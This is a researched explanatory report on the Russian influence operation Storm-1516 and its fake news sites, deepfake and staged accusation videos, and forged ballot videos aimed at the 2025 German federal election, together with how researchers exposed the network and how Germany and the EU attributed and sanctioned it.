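# Storm-1516's fake videos of German politicians before the February 2025 federal election

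## Storm-1516 and its network of fake German news sites

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation, a coordinated and covert effort to sway opinion abroad through deception. Its operators make videos in which a supposed witness or whistleblower accuses a politician of something, then spread them through fake news websites and sympathetic influencers. Some videos use hired actors, and others are deepfakes, in which AI has generated or altered a person's face or voice. Between November 2024 and the German federal election of 23 February 2025, the operation targeted Germany, first with false allegations of scandal against leading politicians and then with false claims of ballot fraud backed by faked evidence.

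### The election and Moscow's interest in it

On 6 November 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced the break-up of the governing coalition of his Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). The next election had been due in September 2025, but on 12 November it was brought forward to 23 February, which left the parties a short winter campaign.

Storm-1516 targeted three Green politicians: Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor, economy minister and party's top candidate; Annalena Baerbock, the foreign minister; and Claudia Roth, a member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. It also targeted Friedrich Merz, the candidate for chancellor of the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU), and Marcus Faber of the FDP, who chaired the Bundestag's defence committee. It treated the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with a friendlier line on Russia, favourably.

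Moscow's potential gains mostly concerned Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia-linked AI websites aim to dupe German voters, study finds* (2025) described sites that attacked supporters of NATO and Ukraine, especially the Greens, and published favourable articles about the AfD. Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025) also describes broader aims of inflaming divisions inside Germany, stirring up feeling against the United States and the European Union, and weakening unity in NATO.

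The operation's longer record fits that reading. In May 2025 the SGDSN, the French government's secretariat for defence and national security, published a study by VIGINUM, its agency that tracks foreign interference online. The study covers 77 Storm-1516 operations from August 2023 to early March 2025. Of these, 35 targeted Ukraine, its leaders or their circle, and the analysts think the operators probably hoped to get Western aid suspended. Germany was paying for some of that aid, so its election gave them another way to pursue that goal.

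### Storm-1516, John Mark Dougan and the R-FBI

Recorded Future calls Storm-1516 "CopyCop", while the SGDSN uses that name only for the fake news sites, which it treats as one part of Storm-1516. Microsoft itself switched to "Neva Flood" in March 2025, though most researchers still use the older name.

Storm-1516 had already targeted the 2024 US presidential election, with at least twelve operations by the SGDSN's count. It released a staged video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run, and credited the story to a San Francisco news outlet that did not exist. In October, it spread a false accusation of sexual abuse against Harris's running mate, Tim Walz.

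Researchers connect the websites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who moved to Russia in 2016. In January 2025 Pfaller, Schmid and Sadeghi (2025) called the German network only "apparently linked" to him in *Russian Propagandist Turns His Sights to German Election*, written for NewsGuard, an American firm that rates news sites. They compared it with 171 American sites that they attribute to him. By May the SGDSN had traced the infrastructure to Dougan's personal websites from 2017, tied at least 293 sites to it, and concluded that he registers and maintains them. On 10 May 2024 alone, he registered at least 84 addresses that imitated news outlets. The SGDSN says he may also help to write the stories. Dougan denies any link to the German sites and any tie to the Russian state, including the GRU. The US Treasury says the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, directed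 and paid for such work. The European Union sanctioned him in December 2025 over the fake sites, and Russia gave him a medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*.

Evidence points to close cooperation between Storm-1516 and the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), but does not show who gives the orders. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the oligarch who also founded the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", set up the foundation in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights group and, unlike Storm-1516, publishes its false "investigations" of Western governments under its own name. Prigozhin died in August 2023, the month Storm-1516 first appeared, and Microsoft believes that veterans of his agency went on to work in the new operation. In *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari compared who first posted the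 two groups' German material and found many of the same influencers, which they doubt is a coincidence. The fake news sites have also carried some of the foundation's articles.

### Two other campaigns in the same weeks

At least two other Russian operations targeted the German election, and they are easy to confuse with Storm-1516. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists all three under a single incident.

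Doppelgänger is named for its cloning of real news sites. In this campaign it copied *Der Spiegel* and *Welt* at web addresses that differed only in the ending. Recorded Future attributes it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US sanctions. Doppelgänger also ran seven invented German news brands, including a crime site and one for readers in eastern Germany, which is why it is confused with Storm-1516. The two differ more in how they find readers. Doppelgänger relies on masses of fake social media accounts with few followers, while Storm-1516 gets its stories to real people who already have an audience. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has followed Storm-1516 closely, considers this the main reason Storm-1516 does better.

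Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, is the operation Microsoft calls Storm-1679. It puts forged logos of broadcasters, police forces and universities on short videos, sometimes with an AI-generated voice over real footage. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, monitored 48 of the operation's accounts on X. ISD's *Coordinated disinformation network uses AI, media impersonation to target German election* (2025) reports that more than 6,000 bot accounts repost the videos, often within the same minute, and tag journalists and fact-checkers. None of the posts was in German, so ISD thinks the operation wanted to overwhelm fact-checkers and mislead people abroad. Recorded Future believes it also aimed to influence German voters and their turnout. The lack of German posts makes ISD's view more convincing, at least for the accounts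 it monitored. Storm-1516, by contrast, wrote its German stories in German and hosted them on sites with German names.

### How researchers found the sites

In December 2024 the site Presseneu published a false article about a migration agreement with Kenya, and it was still online in January. In *Influence operation exposed*, Hock, Bernhard and colleagues (2025) describe how the article led them and other reporters at CORRECTIV, a German non-profit newsroom, to look up the server behind presseneu.de. They found two more similarly built sites on it that nobody had yet seen in use.

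The reporters compared three sites and worked with the Gnida Project, an anonymous volunteer group that tracks Russian disinformation, to turn their common features into search criteria. Whoever registered the domains had entered random combinations of names and street addresses. The Gmail addresses also followed a pattern, and each was linked to three sites. Many of the sites carried the same articles in slightly different words. Searching for these traits turned up dozens more sites. The list of domains published with CORRECTIV's *Einflussoperation enttarnt* (2025) shows the same grouping by three, with the 27 sites registered with the hosting company Hostinger between 21 and 25 November spread evenly across nine server addresses.

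The three published totals differ because researchers counted the same network under slightly different rules, and they should not be treated as independent discoveries. The Gnida Project's *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* reported "at least 95" sites and listed 96 names. CORRECTIV's 102 German domains are those 96 plus six others. Five of the six had already carried a false story, and the sixth shared a server with one of them. Recorded Future's "at least 94" are the Gnida names minus two.

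The starting dates differ for the same reason. CORRECTIV dates the build-up from 19 November, when the operators registered two of its extra six, while Recorded Future starts on 21 November with Presseneu and its two neighbours. Either way the work began within nine days of the announcement of the election date. The 96 names common to Gnida and CORRECTIV came in batches, one hosting company at a time:

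| Date of registration | Hosting company | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| 21–25 November 2024 | Hostinger (Lithuania) | 27 |
| 29–30 November 2024 | Namecheap (United States) | 33 |
| 7–14 December 2024 | SIM-Networks (Germany) | 30 |
| 30 December 2024 – 5 January 2025 | Namecheap and Hostinger | 6 |

The evidence makes a good case that the network as a whole belongs to Storm-1516. The SGDSN found that berliner-wochenzeitung.de, which carried a false story about an attack on a Berlin mosque in July 2024, used the same server addresses as a forged campaign site for Emmanuel Macron's coalition in France. A common server is weak evidence by itself, since hosting companies put many unrelated customers on one machine, and the SGDSN notes that these operators like to use such shared servers. But Linvill, who looked at some of the German sites for CORRECTIV, called them "clearly consistent" with earlier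 ones in their off-the-shelf tools, the way they took articles from real media and the people who spread them. For a site that never carried a false story, the case rests on the registration pattern and the recycled text.

Hock and colleagues were struck by how little the operators had done to hide. The American sites had used Cloudflare, a service that conceals where a website is hosted, but the German ones did not. The SGDSN does see some caution in the near-constant changes of page design, which make it harder to find the sites by their appearance. These changes did little to hide the sites from anyone who checked their registrations.

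### What the sites published

The sites looked like small news outlets. Some had Berlin, Hamburg or Munich in their names, and a few took their names from newspapers that had closed long ago, such as the *Berliner Tageblatt* and the *Hamburger Anzeiger*. When the Gnida Project checked, only Presseneu had an Impressum, the notice German law requires to identify who is responsible for a site.

Most of the sites were idle at first. On 7 January 2025, a first wave of 443 posts appeared on 74 of them, about six per site. The operators took articles from existing outlets, used an AI language model to reword them, and published a different version of the same article on each of many sites. According to Gnida, the AI-written articles all had the same publication time, 9:00 UTC, which suggests an automatic schedule. Recorded Future also found leftover formatting symbols in the published articles,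 of the kind a language model puts around headings and bold text.

The network had already used this method on its American sites. According to Recorded Future (2024), it copied articles within 24 hours of their appearance, altered them and posted them under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists. NewsGuard traced material on the German sites to the right-wing outlets *Compact* and *Philosophia Perennis*, the blog *NachDenkSeiten* and the German service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Recorded Future adds *Der Spiegel*, the Marxist daily *Junge Welt* and *Deutschland Kurier*, which is close to the AfD. Most of the articles contained no outright invention, but the choice of stories gave the sites their slant. Many were about immigration, energy prices, Ukraine and Alice Weidel, the AfD's chairwoman.

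Very few of the sites carried a false story of Storm-1516's own. Six of the 102 had done so when CORRECTIV first published its list on 23 January 2025, and eight had by 4 February. The rest served as cover and as spares. A reader who follows a link to a shocking article and clicks around will find a site full of ordinary news, which makes the false article look less odd. Recorded Future described this as the purpose of the automated content, and had judged in 2024 that such filler was unlikely to sway voters nearly as much as the targeted stories. Spare sites are useful because fact-checkers soon expose any site that carries a fake, and the operators can then move on to another. Some sites posed as something other than a newspaper. For example, wehrpflicht2025.de imitated an official German military page to carry a single false story about a call-up of 500,000 soldiers.

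The operators used sites from the reserve even after the sites were exposed. The seventh and eighth sites, nrtv.online and w-a-munchen.de, were listed as unused when the list was published. A week later, the operators posted a false story about Habeck and Roth on nrtv.online, and a few days after that they posted one about Merz on w-a-munchen.de. CORRECTIV had by then asked the hosting companies for comment. SIM-Networks replied that it would act only on a court order or a prosecutor's instructions, Hostinger said it was looking into the matter, and Namecheap did not answer.

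### The Kenya story, step by step

The article that exposed the network is also an example of information laundering, the practice of passing a false story through several outlets to hide its origin and make it seem independently sourced. The SGDSN found laundering in at least half of the 77 operations it examined, mostly through news sites in Africa and the Middle East.

On 13 September 2024, Germany and Kenya signed a migration agreement, which the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *New element successfully added to migration policy* (2024) presents as a way to bring in skilled workers and return Kenyans who have no right to stay. Within two days, an exaggerated version was circulating. The ministry had to deny that the deal provided for 250,000 workers, as Kinyanjui (2024) reported in *Germany denies reports on labour deal to welcome 250,000 Kenyans* for Kenya's Citizen Digital.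 A senior official at Kenya's foreign ministry explained in The Standard's *Government clarifies labor agreement with Germany, dismisses claims of 250,000 jobs* that the agreement set no number. Storm-1516's much larger figure, 1.9 million, therefore referred to a genuine treaty and reached a public that had already heard one inflated number.

The false figure first appeared in Africa. On 17 December the Kenyan news site *Tuko* published it in an article labelled "sponsored". The news site *The South African* published another, and told CORRECTIV that it had received 12,000 rand (about 620 euros) for the piece. A man who said he was the intermediary later contacted the reporters and called the article "part of a larger paid campaign", but he would not name his client, and the payment has not been traced beyond him.

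On 19 December Presseneu published the German version, under a headline saying that Germany "plans to import 1.9 million Kenyan workers". It cited *Tuko* and *The South African*. This step laundered the story, because a suspicious reader who checked would find apparently independent reports from two established African outlets, and only the small print would show that somebody had paid for them. Germans who shared the story could also now link to a German news site instead of a foreign advertisement.

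The article was circulating on X and Telegram within hours. Alina Lipp, a pro-Russian influencer, posted it the same day to her Telegram channel, which had more than 180,000 subscribers. Hock and colleagues noticed that Lipp, the pro-Russian activist Jovica Jović, and Michael Wittwer, a former candidate of the far-right party Pro Chemnitz, were repeatedly among the first to share Storm-1516's German stories. All three had some connection with the R-FBI, though Jović says the foundation used his material without his agreement.

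Nobody has shown that any of them took money for it. Jović told CORRECTIV that he had never been offered any, and Lipp did not reply. But in the American campaign, an X user with hundreds of thousands of followers told CNN that a pro-Russian propagandist in Australia had paid him 100 dollars a time to post videos and memes.

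## The false videos about Habeck, Merz and other politicians

Hock and colleagues identify the propagandist in Australia as Simeon Boikov. He also helped spread Storm-1516's German stories and was among the first to post its false claim about Annalena Baerbock on X. That claim dates from the summer of 2024, before the coalition broke up.

### Baerbock and Faber

The operators registered zeitgeschenen.de on 24 July 2024, apparently misspelling the German word for current events. In August they used it for an article falsely alleging that Baerbock had met a gigolo on trips to Africa. They cited a report in Nigeria's *Daily Post* that was actually an advertisement. They used the same laundering method four months later for the Kenya story.

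ISD's *Country Report* (2025), which covers foreign interference in the election, classifies the story about Baerbock as gendered disinformation, meaning false claims about a woman politician's sexuality or appearance. Baerbock had already faced such claims in the 2021 campaign. Hock and colleagues still found posts about the story on X in January 2025, after it had been debunked.

The next target was Marcus Faber. On 5 November 2024 the operators began to spread a video in which a man accused him of having worked for Russia. They presented the speaker as Christian Blume, a former party colleague of Faber's, and repeated the false accusation on anderemeinung.de ("different opinion"), a site they had registered twelve days earlier. Hock and colleagues, who first reported on the video, call it a deepfake. Faber firmly supports Ukraine, which made the accusation implausible, and he told the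 reporters: "I would have expected more sophistication from Russian propaganda."

Hock and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the video because the governing coalition collapsed the next day. Storm-1516 was therefore attacking German politicians before there was an early election to target.

### The abuse claim against Habeck

From 5 December, the operators spread a video in which a woman falsely accused Robert Habeck of sexually abusing her years earlier, when she was young. The accusation appeared on echozeit.com, a site named "Echo der Zeit" that the operators had registered on 19 November.

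The site went offline on 6 December, according to a note written the next day and preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2024), a collection of the notes that X users write to correct misleading posts. The note's writer also called the accusation invented, pointed out that the site was new, and linked to rebuttals by the news site t-online and by Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking group. An anonymous note is weak evidence by itself, but the registration date in CORRECTIV's list of domains confirms that the site was barely two weeks old.

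Most of the public evidence against the story concerns its origin. The site belonged to the network, and the people who shared the story early had shared other Storm-1516 fakes. ISD adds that the accusation closely resembles the false one against Tim Walz two months earlier. Fact-checkers have little else to examine because the story alleges a private encounter from years ago.

### The paintings from the Gemäldegalerie

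On 30 January 2025, the operators uploaded the next video about a politician to nrtv.online, a site that called itself "Narrativ". The video accused Habeck and Claudia Roth of helping Ukrainians steal 50 paintings, supposedly worth 100 million euros, from the storerooms of the Gemäldegalerie, a museum of old masters in Berlin. The theft was invented, as was the claim that the thieves had sold the paintings to private collectors.

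Recorded Future describes the story's invented money trail, in which the gallery received 50,000 euros in compensation from an account that led back to Ukraine's national bank and to United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. Roth was the federal government's commissioner for culture at the time, which made her a plausible choice for a story about a museum. The detail about United24 made donations to Ukraine look like part of a swindle.

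The German international broadcaster DW, working with ARD and Bayerischer Rundfunk, put the allegations to the Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation, which owned the paintings (*Fact check*, 2025). The foundation said all the allegations were false. As the supposed victim of the theft, it was in the best position to know whether 50 paintings were missing. A reader who believed in the plot might not have trusted its answer, because in the story the gallery had also accepted money. The only evidence for the allegations was the material on the site, which DW describes as a fake witness statement and forged documents. DW did not say who the witness was supposed to be.

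### The claim about Merz's health

On 3 February the operators began to spread a video about Friedrich Merz. They used w-a-munchen.de, which presented itself as a weekly news review from Munich, to claim falsely that he had a mental illness and had suffered a breakdown in 2017 and covered it up. The supposed proof was a statement by a psychiatrist called Albert Mertens and a medical form with his stamp.

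DW found a mistake on the stamp, which described Mertens as a "psychological psychotherapist", a different profession from psychiatrist in Germany. The Federal Chamber of Psychotherapists told DW that nobody of that name was registered in North Rhine-Westphalia, where Merz lives. The chamber also found no practice at the address on the form that was entitled to issue it.

CORRECTIV also published a fact-check on 19 February, which rejected the claim that Merz had received psychological treatment at the Karolinen-Hospital in Arnsberg, according to the fact-check database CIMPLE Explorer (2025). The refutation about Merz is the most convincing of the refutations of these videos, because it relies on professional registers that neither he nor his party controls.

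However, DW published only five days before the vote, 15 days after the video began to spread. CORRECTIV had added the Munich site's new story to its list of Storm-1516 domains by 4 February, so anyone following the researchers could learn within a day that the story came from a Russian operation. They had to wait two weeks to learn what was wrong with the medical form.

People who shared the video repeatedly mentioned that Merz wanted to give Ukraine Taurus cruise missiles, a much disputed proposal in Germany. This made his supposed illness an argument against the policy. The operators may have chosen this smear because voters would find a candidate for chancellor who might send long-range missiles more alarming if they also thought he was unstable.

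### The foundation's own accusations

A second false story about Merz came from the R-FBI, not Storm-1516. From 3 January the foundation spread a video accusing him and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission and a former German defence minister, of child abuse. The accusation was as baseless as the one against Habeck. Recorded Future notes that the foundation's false investigations often cite anonymous sources.

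Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari set out the two groups' output side by side. Smirnova works at CeMAS, a German research centre on conspiracy theories and extremism, and Nazari at Alliance4Europe, which coordinates work against disinformation. They listed twelve items that the groups had spread in Germany after 1 November 2024, and ten of them have a known starting date:

| Start of distribution | False claim | Source |
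|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Marcus Faber is a Russian agent | Storm-1516 |
| 26 November 2024 | Germany will introduce compulsory military service | Storm-1516 |
| 27 November 2024 | The government plans a "digital concentration camp" | R-FBI |
| 5 December 2024 | Robert Habeck committed child abuse | Storm-1516 |
| 19 December 2024 | 1.9 million Kenyan workers are coming to Germany | Storm-1516 |
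| 3 January 2025 | Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen committed child abuse | R-FBI |
| 23 January 2025 | An Islamist murdered a young German woman | Storm-1516 |
| 31 January 2025 | Habeck, Roth and Ukrainian officials were involved in art theft | Storm-1516 |
| 3 February 2025 | Merz has a mental illness | Storm-1516 |
| 4 February 2025 | Ukraine and the Greens recruited saboteurs in Germany | R-FBI |

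The eleventh item was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a house once owned by Hitler. The researchers class the twelfth as propaganda rather than a false claim. They date each item from when people began to share it, which can be slightly after publication. Recorded Future, for example, dates the foundation's "digital concentration camp" article to 24 November and the upload of the video about the paintings to 30 January.

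The operators targeted more than politicians. In the murder story, they used the case of a real missing woman to stir up hostility towards Muslims.

ISD says that accounts linked to Storm-1516 and the R-FBI also made abuse allegations against Janine Wissler of the Left party and Armin Laschet, the CDU's candidate for chancellor in 2021, but it does not say which group was responsible. Its table of false stories also includes some about Chancellor Scholz and President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, which it does not attribute to either group. Operation Overload was also accusing German politicians of crimes in the same weeks, so an accusation of this kind is not enough to show that a false story came from Storm-1516.

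### How the stories were built

Most of the stories about politicians depend on one person's word. Such an accusation is easy to produce, and often only the accused can contradict it, but readers expect a denial whether or not the accusation is true. Setting the event well in the past also helps the operators. Merz held no political office in 2017, so there was no public diary or press coverage to compare with the story. The woman in the Kamala Harris video similarly spoke of an accident in 2011.

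The fake news site then presented the accusation as a news report with a headline, so people could share a link to an article instead of just a clip of a stranger. The operators registered the Faber and Habeck sites about two weeks before using them. For the later two videos, they used sites they had held in reserve, nrtv.online for 69 days and w-a-munchen.de for 51.

Forged documents made the later stories more elaborate, but they also gave fact-checkers details to verify, such as the stamp and address that DW asked the psychotherapists' chamber about. The accusation against Habeck was cruder and gave them fewer such details, which made it harder to refute.

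Habeck, Merz and Faber were obvious targets because all three favoured strong support for Ukraine, and two of the stories involved Ukraine directly. Plausibility seems to have mattered less, as Faber noticed. Hock and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to keep rumours circulating. The Baerbock story fits this, since it kept spreading long after it was exposed.

### Actors or AI

Only the Faber video has a specific published finding about how it was made. Hock and colleagues call it a deepfake but do not explain how they established this. They say the operation generally uses actors or deepfake technology, which does not establish which was used for Habeck's accuser. DW reports fake testimony and forged papers in the art theft video, and Recorded Future refers generally to "inauthentic videos or deepfakes". Nobody has publicly shown whether the man presented as Merz's psychiatrist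 was a hired actor, an AI-generated figure or an actor whose face or voice the operators had altered.

ISD appears to contradict this when it describes twelve items from Storm-1516 and the R-FBI as "AI-generated articles" or videos. The number matches the list by Smirnova and colleagues, and ISD cites Alliance4Europe's work on the two groups. But Smirnova and colleagues wrote of "staged or AI-manipulated" videos and did not say that AI had produced all twelve items. In the same report, ISD also says that Storm-1516 is known for "manipulated and staged videos". ISD's "AI-generated" label is therefore more likely a loose summary than the result of a technical examination, and it is poor evidence about any single video.

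Official statements do not settle the matter either. In December 2025, a German government spokesman blamed a GRU-backed think tank in Moscow, among others, for spreading deepfakes and other artificially generated material, but he was describing the work of several groups together (The Moscow Times, 2025). On Habeck and Merz in particular, StratPost's *Berlin Accuses Russia of Cyberattack, Election Meddling* reports only that the operation produced false testimonies. VIGINUM's study of the operation's campaigns in several countries found both deepfakes and videos of varying quality, some with amateur actors.

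Of the four videos from November to February, one was a deepfake, according to CORRECTIV, and the method behind the other three is unknown. AI's role in the text of the fake news sites is better documented. How a video was made matters because software that looks for traces of AI will find none in an unaltered recording of an actor. DW's questions about the stamp and the address would have exposed the Merz story whether or not the video was made with AI.

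Storm-1516 has since used AI for video on a much larger scale. The Ukrainian Week reports that Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from the operation in the first three months of 2026. The operation also still used actors posing as whistleblowers. The German campaign relied on a handful of stories, each made for a particular target, so the 2026 figure does not reflect its scale.

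### The first people to share the stories

Smirnova and colleagues also found that ten German-speaking accounts had shared at least two of the twelve items soon after they appeared. They include Alina Lipp, Jovica Jović and Michael Wittwer, as well as the pro-Russian activists Daniel Gugger and Alena Dirksen, who until recently owned a Russian restaurant in the Saxon town of Mittweida. The other five accounts use the names Linda Bergmann, Jens Menke, wika la loca, The Billboard Truck and Mina7777. The Linda Bergmann account shared the most items, with seven, followed by Jens Menke with six and Gugger with five.

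Some of these accounts are anonymous or use pseudonyms, but the researchers saw no sign of automated behavior. Unlike the bots of Operation Overload, the accounts are run by people, and their followers have chosen to read them.

Some of the ten influencers shared material from both Storm-1516 and the R-FBI. Part of this overlap has an innocent explanation, since people with pro-Russian views tend to like the same stories, but that does not explain the speed of the sharing as well. Echozeit.com, for example, was two weeks old and had no readers of its own, so somebody had to draw attention to it. The influencers may have received links directly or followed another account that did. Either would be consistent with a shared distribution network and would not require one organisation to run both groups.

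The same pattern appeared before Moldova's election later in 2025. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes a set of accounts that systematically spread articles by both groups. Some belonged to real pro-Russian influencers, while others posed as journalists, news websites or famous people.

### What is known about payment

Recorded Future says the operators have paid influencers in other campaigns, and DW mentions paid influencers in describing how the German sites worked. But DW gives no German example, and Smirnova and colleagues say that whether anyone in Germany took money cannot be determined from public data. Dirksen, like Jović, told CORRECTIV that she had received no offer. She added, "I wouldn't be surprised if something like that does happen."

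The only German hint of paid promotion comes from a right-wing influencer known as "Ganesha" on X. In early December he wrote that he had turned down a "patriotic shop" that offered to pay him to post advertisements, and so had avoided sharing something that was "almost certainly fake news". Hock and colleagues say he was referring to the Habeck story. He later shared the Kenya article, joking that he had not been paid for it by Putin, Mossad or Trump. He did not answer the reporters' questions.

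His post is unconfirmed, and he does not name a client. If it is accurate, somebody offered money to spread the Habeck story under the guise of ordinary advertising, much as an intermediary bought space for the Kenya story in African news outlets. An influencer who accepted such an offer might not have known that he was working for a Russian operation.

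## The fake ballot videos and the German government's response

In the last week before the vote, the operators turned from politicians to the election itself. They falsely claimed that postal ballots in Leipzig left out the AfD, and then that somebody in Hamburg was shredding votes for the party.

### The Leipzig ballots

Germany's intelligence services date the Leipzig video to 17 February 2025, and the SGDSN dates it to the 18th. On the 18th, an X user posted a series of clips in English as proof that the city's ballots had no space for the AfD. Germans vote once for a local candidate and once for a party list, and the ballots in the clips had no AfD option for either vote. The user argued that this could invalidate the whole election and tagged Elon Musk, who had publicly backed the party.

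*Videos Do NOT Show Authentic German Election Ballots With AfD Left Out* (Malashenko, 2025) compared the clips with the public sample ballot for the same constituency, Leipzig I. The AfD was number one on the real ballot, but the forged list began at number two, with a different party. The forgers had apparently copied the real layout and removed the top row without renumbering the rest.

A sample ballot only shows what the printers were meant to produce, so the city also had to rule out a misprint, which it did on 18 February. All the Leipzig ballots available at that point came from a single batch, so a misprint omitting the AfD would have affected the more than 140,000 already sent to postal voters. The city had received no reports of a missing party. It also promised to tell its election workers about the forgeries so that they could recognise any that turned up in the count. Saxony's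 criminal police were already investigating.

### The Hamburg shredder

The second video was circulating by 20 February. According to The Journal's *Debunked* (2025), it shows a person's hands opening light-red postal voting envelopes. A voice reads out the choice on each ballot, and the person shreds votes for one party.

Hamburg's election office called the documents forgeries the same day. The envelopes in the video had rounded flaps that stuck down at three points, while the official ones have a straight flap that sticks along its whole width. The shade of red and the labels also differed. Oliver Rudolf, the state election officer, called such videos "a perfidious attempt to delegitimise our democratic and free elections". The state police began an investigation.

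Storm-1516 had used this plot before. On 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the American presidential election, it released a fake video of votes for Donald Trump being destroyed in Pennsylvania. The SGDSN says that when the operators targeted the German election, they generally chose German-speaking accounts to post material first, and it cites a post about the supposedly destroyed AfD ballots as an example. The agency thinks such accounts were probably paid, but it offers no proof of payment in this case.

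Officials in both cities cited the paper materials in the videos as evidence of forgery, and neither city's officials mentioned any sign of AI. Someone could have made the props with just a printer, some envelopes and a shredder.

### Why the operators attacked the count

A false story about Merz's health could help the operators mainly by changing votes, so it lost much of its value once the polls closed. A story about election fraud remains useful afterwards because disappointed supporters can use it to explain their party's result.

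The natural audience for the videos was therefore AfD voters. The party was polling second at about 20 percent, and it already complained that its rivals were excluding it by refusing to work with it. Maximilian Kall, the Interior Ministry's spokesman, said the Leipzig story was meant to suggest that the AfD was being treated unfairly, as Firstpost's *‘Storm-1516’: Germany warns of Russian disinformation campaign ahead of election* (2025) reports.

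It is less clear that the videos would have helped the AfD win votes. Someone who believed that officials were shredding AfD ballots might have voted at a polling station instead of by post, or not voted at all. The ministry thought the campaign was meant both to help the party and to "destroy confidence in democracy", and the second aim explains these videos better.

The officials who had to refute the fraud stories were themselves under suspicion, so a voter who distrusted the election office had little reason to accept its denial. The numbering on the ballot and the shape of the envelope were more useful evidence because people could check them without trusting the office. The officials also responded much faster than the fact-checkers who examined the Merz video.

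### Warnings before the vote

In November 2024, the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, issued a general warning about foreign interference. Members of the FDP then asked the government about the danger. The government's reply, *Hybride Angriffe und Desinformation im Vorfeld der Bundestagswahl* (2025), is dated 21 January, two days before CORRECTIV published its list of fake news sites. The reply covers disinformation and hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as hacking, sabotage and propaganda, usually without open military force.

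The Interior Ministry cautiously linked the ballot videos to Storm-1516 on 21 February, two days before the vote and after *Der Spiegel* had reported on them. Dawn's *Germany warns of Russian disinformation targeting election* (2025) reports that the ministry spoke of "indications" of a link. A spokesperson quoted in Politico's *Russia-linked fake videos spread German election fraud claims, authorities warn* (2025) said the "characteristics" of the campaign pointed to the operation. The ministry based its attribution on this resemblance, and could hardly have offered much more only days after the videos appeared.

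The ministry also warned of "sleeper" accounts and websites, though CORRECTIV had reported on the reserve of sites a month earlier. Kall judged that the campaign had not reached many people. Reporters also asked about the United States, whose vice-president had just criticised Germany's mainstream parties for shunning the AfD. Kall said officials knew of no disinformation campaigns directed from there.

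The ministry was considering legal action and urged the social media platforms to stop the videos. Some of the accounts that had shared them were gone by then, but new ones kept appearing.

### The attribution of 12 December 2025

The government dropped its cautious wording almost ten months later, on 12 December 2025, when the Foreign Office summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergei Nechayev. The ministry's spokesman, Martin Giese, said Germany was now certain that Russia had tried to influence the election through Storm-1516, according to Connor (2025), in *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*. Giese also blamed the GRU for a cyberattack on German air traffic control in August 2024.

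Giese held the GRU itself responsible for the cyberattack, which he attributed to the hacker group Fancy Bear, but for Storm-1516 he blamed organisations that the GRU supports. Online.UA's *Germany accuses Russia of large-scale cyberattack and disinformation campaign* identifies them as the Moscow think tank Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the "Two-Headed Eagle Movement".

The BfV and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had examined ten items posted on X, Telegram and other platforms between July 2024 and July 2025. StratPost lists eight of them. Five of the eight appeared before the vote: the stories about Baerbock, Habeck, the stolen paintings and Merz's health, and the Leipzig video. StratPost does not list the Hamburg video, although the SGDSN also attributes it to Storm-1516.

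The other three came after the election. In May 2025 the operators put up a supposedly official website with an invented government programme to promote immigration. Two later videos falsely accused Merz, by then chancellor, of profiting from a delivery of Taurus missiles and of killing polar bear cubs on a hunting trip in Canada.

Giese said Germany had "absolutely solid proof" of Russian responsibility but would not go into detail, because that would mean discussing the intelligence services' work, according to The Moscow Times' *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference*. Star Tribune's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* quotes him describing pseudo-investigative research and deepfake image sequences, which researchers had already been writing about for a year or more.

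The announcement therefore added the government's authority to the case but provided no evidence that outsiders could check. In an interview with Göbel (2025), *Russian manipulation*, Julia Smirnova of CeMAS said that her centre had documented the campaign before the election. She still called the official attribution a major step in public communication, saying that explaining what happened helps protect people against further manipulation.

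The German government promised to make Russia "pay a price". It said it would support new EU sanctions on individuals, such as entry bans and asset freezes, and continue to strengthen its support for Ukraine. From January 2026, EU countries would also monitor Russian diplomats' journeys across borders within the Schengen Area, where travellers normally pass without checks.

### Who is on the EU's sanctions list

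Three days after the German announcement, the EU added 12 people and two entities to its sanctions list. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) lists only one of the 12 people, Dougan, because of Storm-1516. It lists three others, all officers of the GRU's Unit 29155, for hacking.

The timing suggests some coordination with Berlin. But the stated reasons for listing Dougan do not mention the German election, and the member states probably needed more than three days to agree on the list.

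The EU had already sanctioned several others in July. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) lists the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the R-FBI, the BRICS Journalist Association, which is linked to the R-FBI, and Simeon Boikov. The case against Boikov included his paying the American influencer to post videos, one of which falsely showed electoral fraud in the state of Georgia.

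The Council wrote that the think tank was "accused of" orchestrating disinformation and "alleged to have worked closely" with the GRU. *Russian hybrid threats*, in which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) announced the same sanctions, calls the think tank "responsible for orchestrating disinformation campaigns" without qualification. The Council's more cautious wording is the better guide to what the EU was prepared to defend, because it is in the legal text.

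### The evidence of GRU backing

The German government kept its proof secret, so everyone else has to judge the GRU's role from what other governments and journalists have published. Servers and domain registrations connect the fake news sites to Dougan, but they cannot show who was paying him or giving him instructions.

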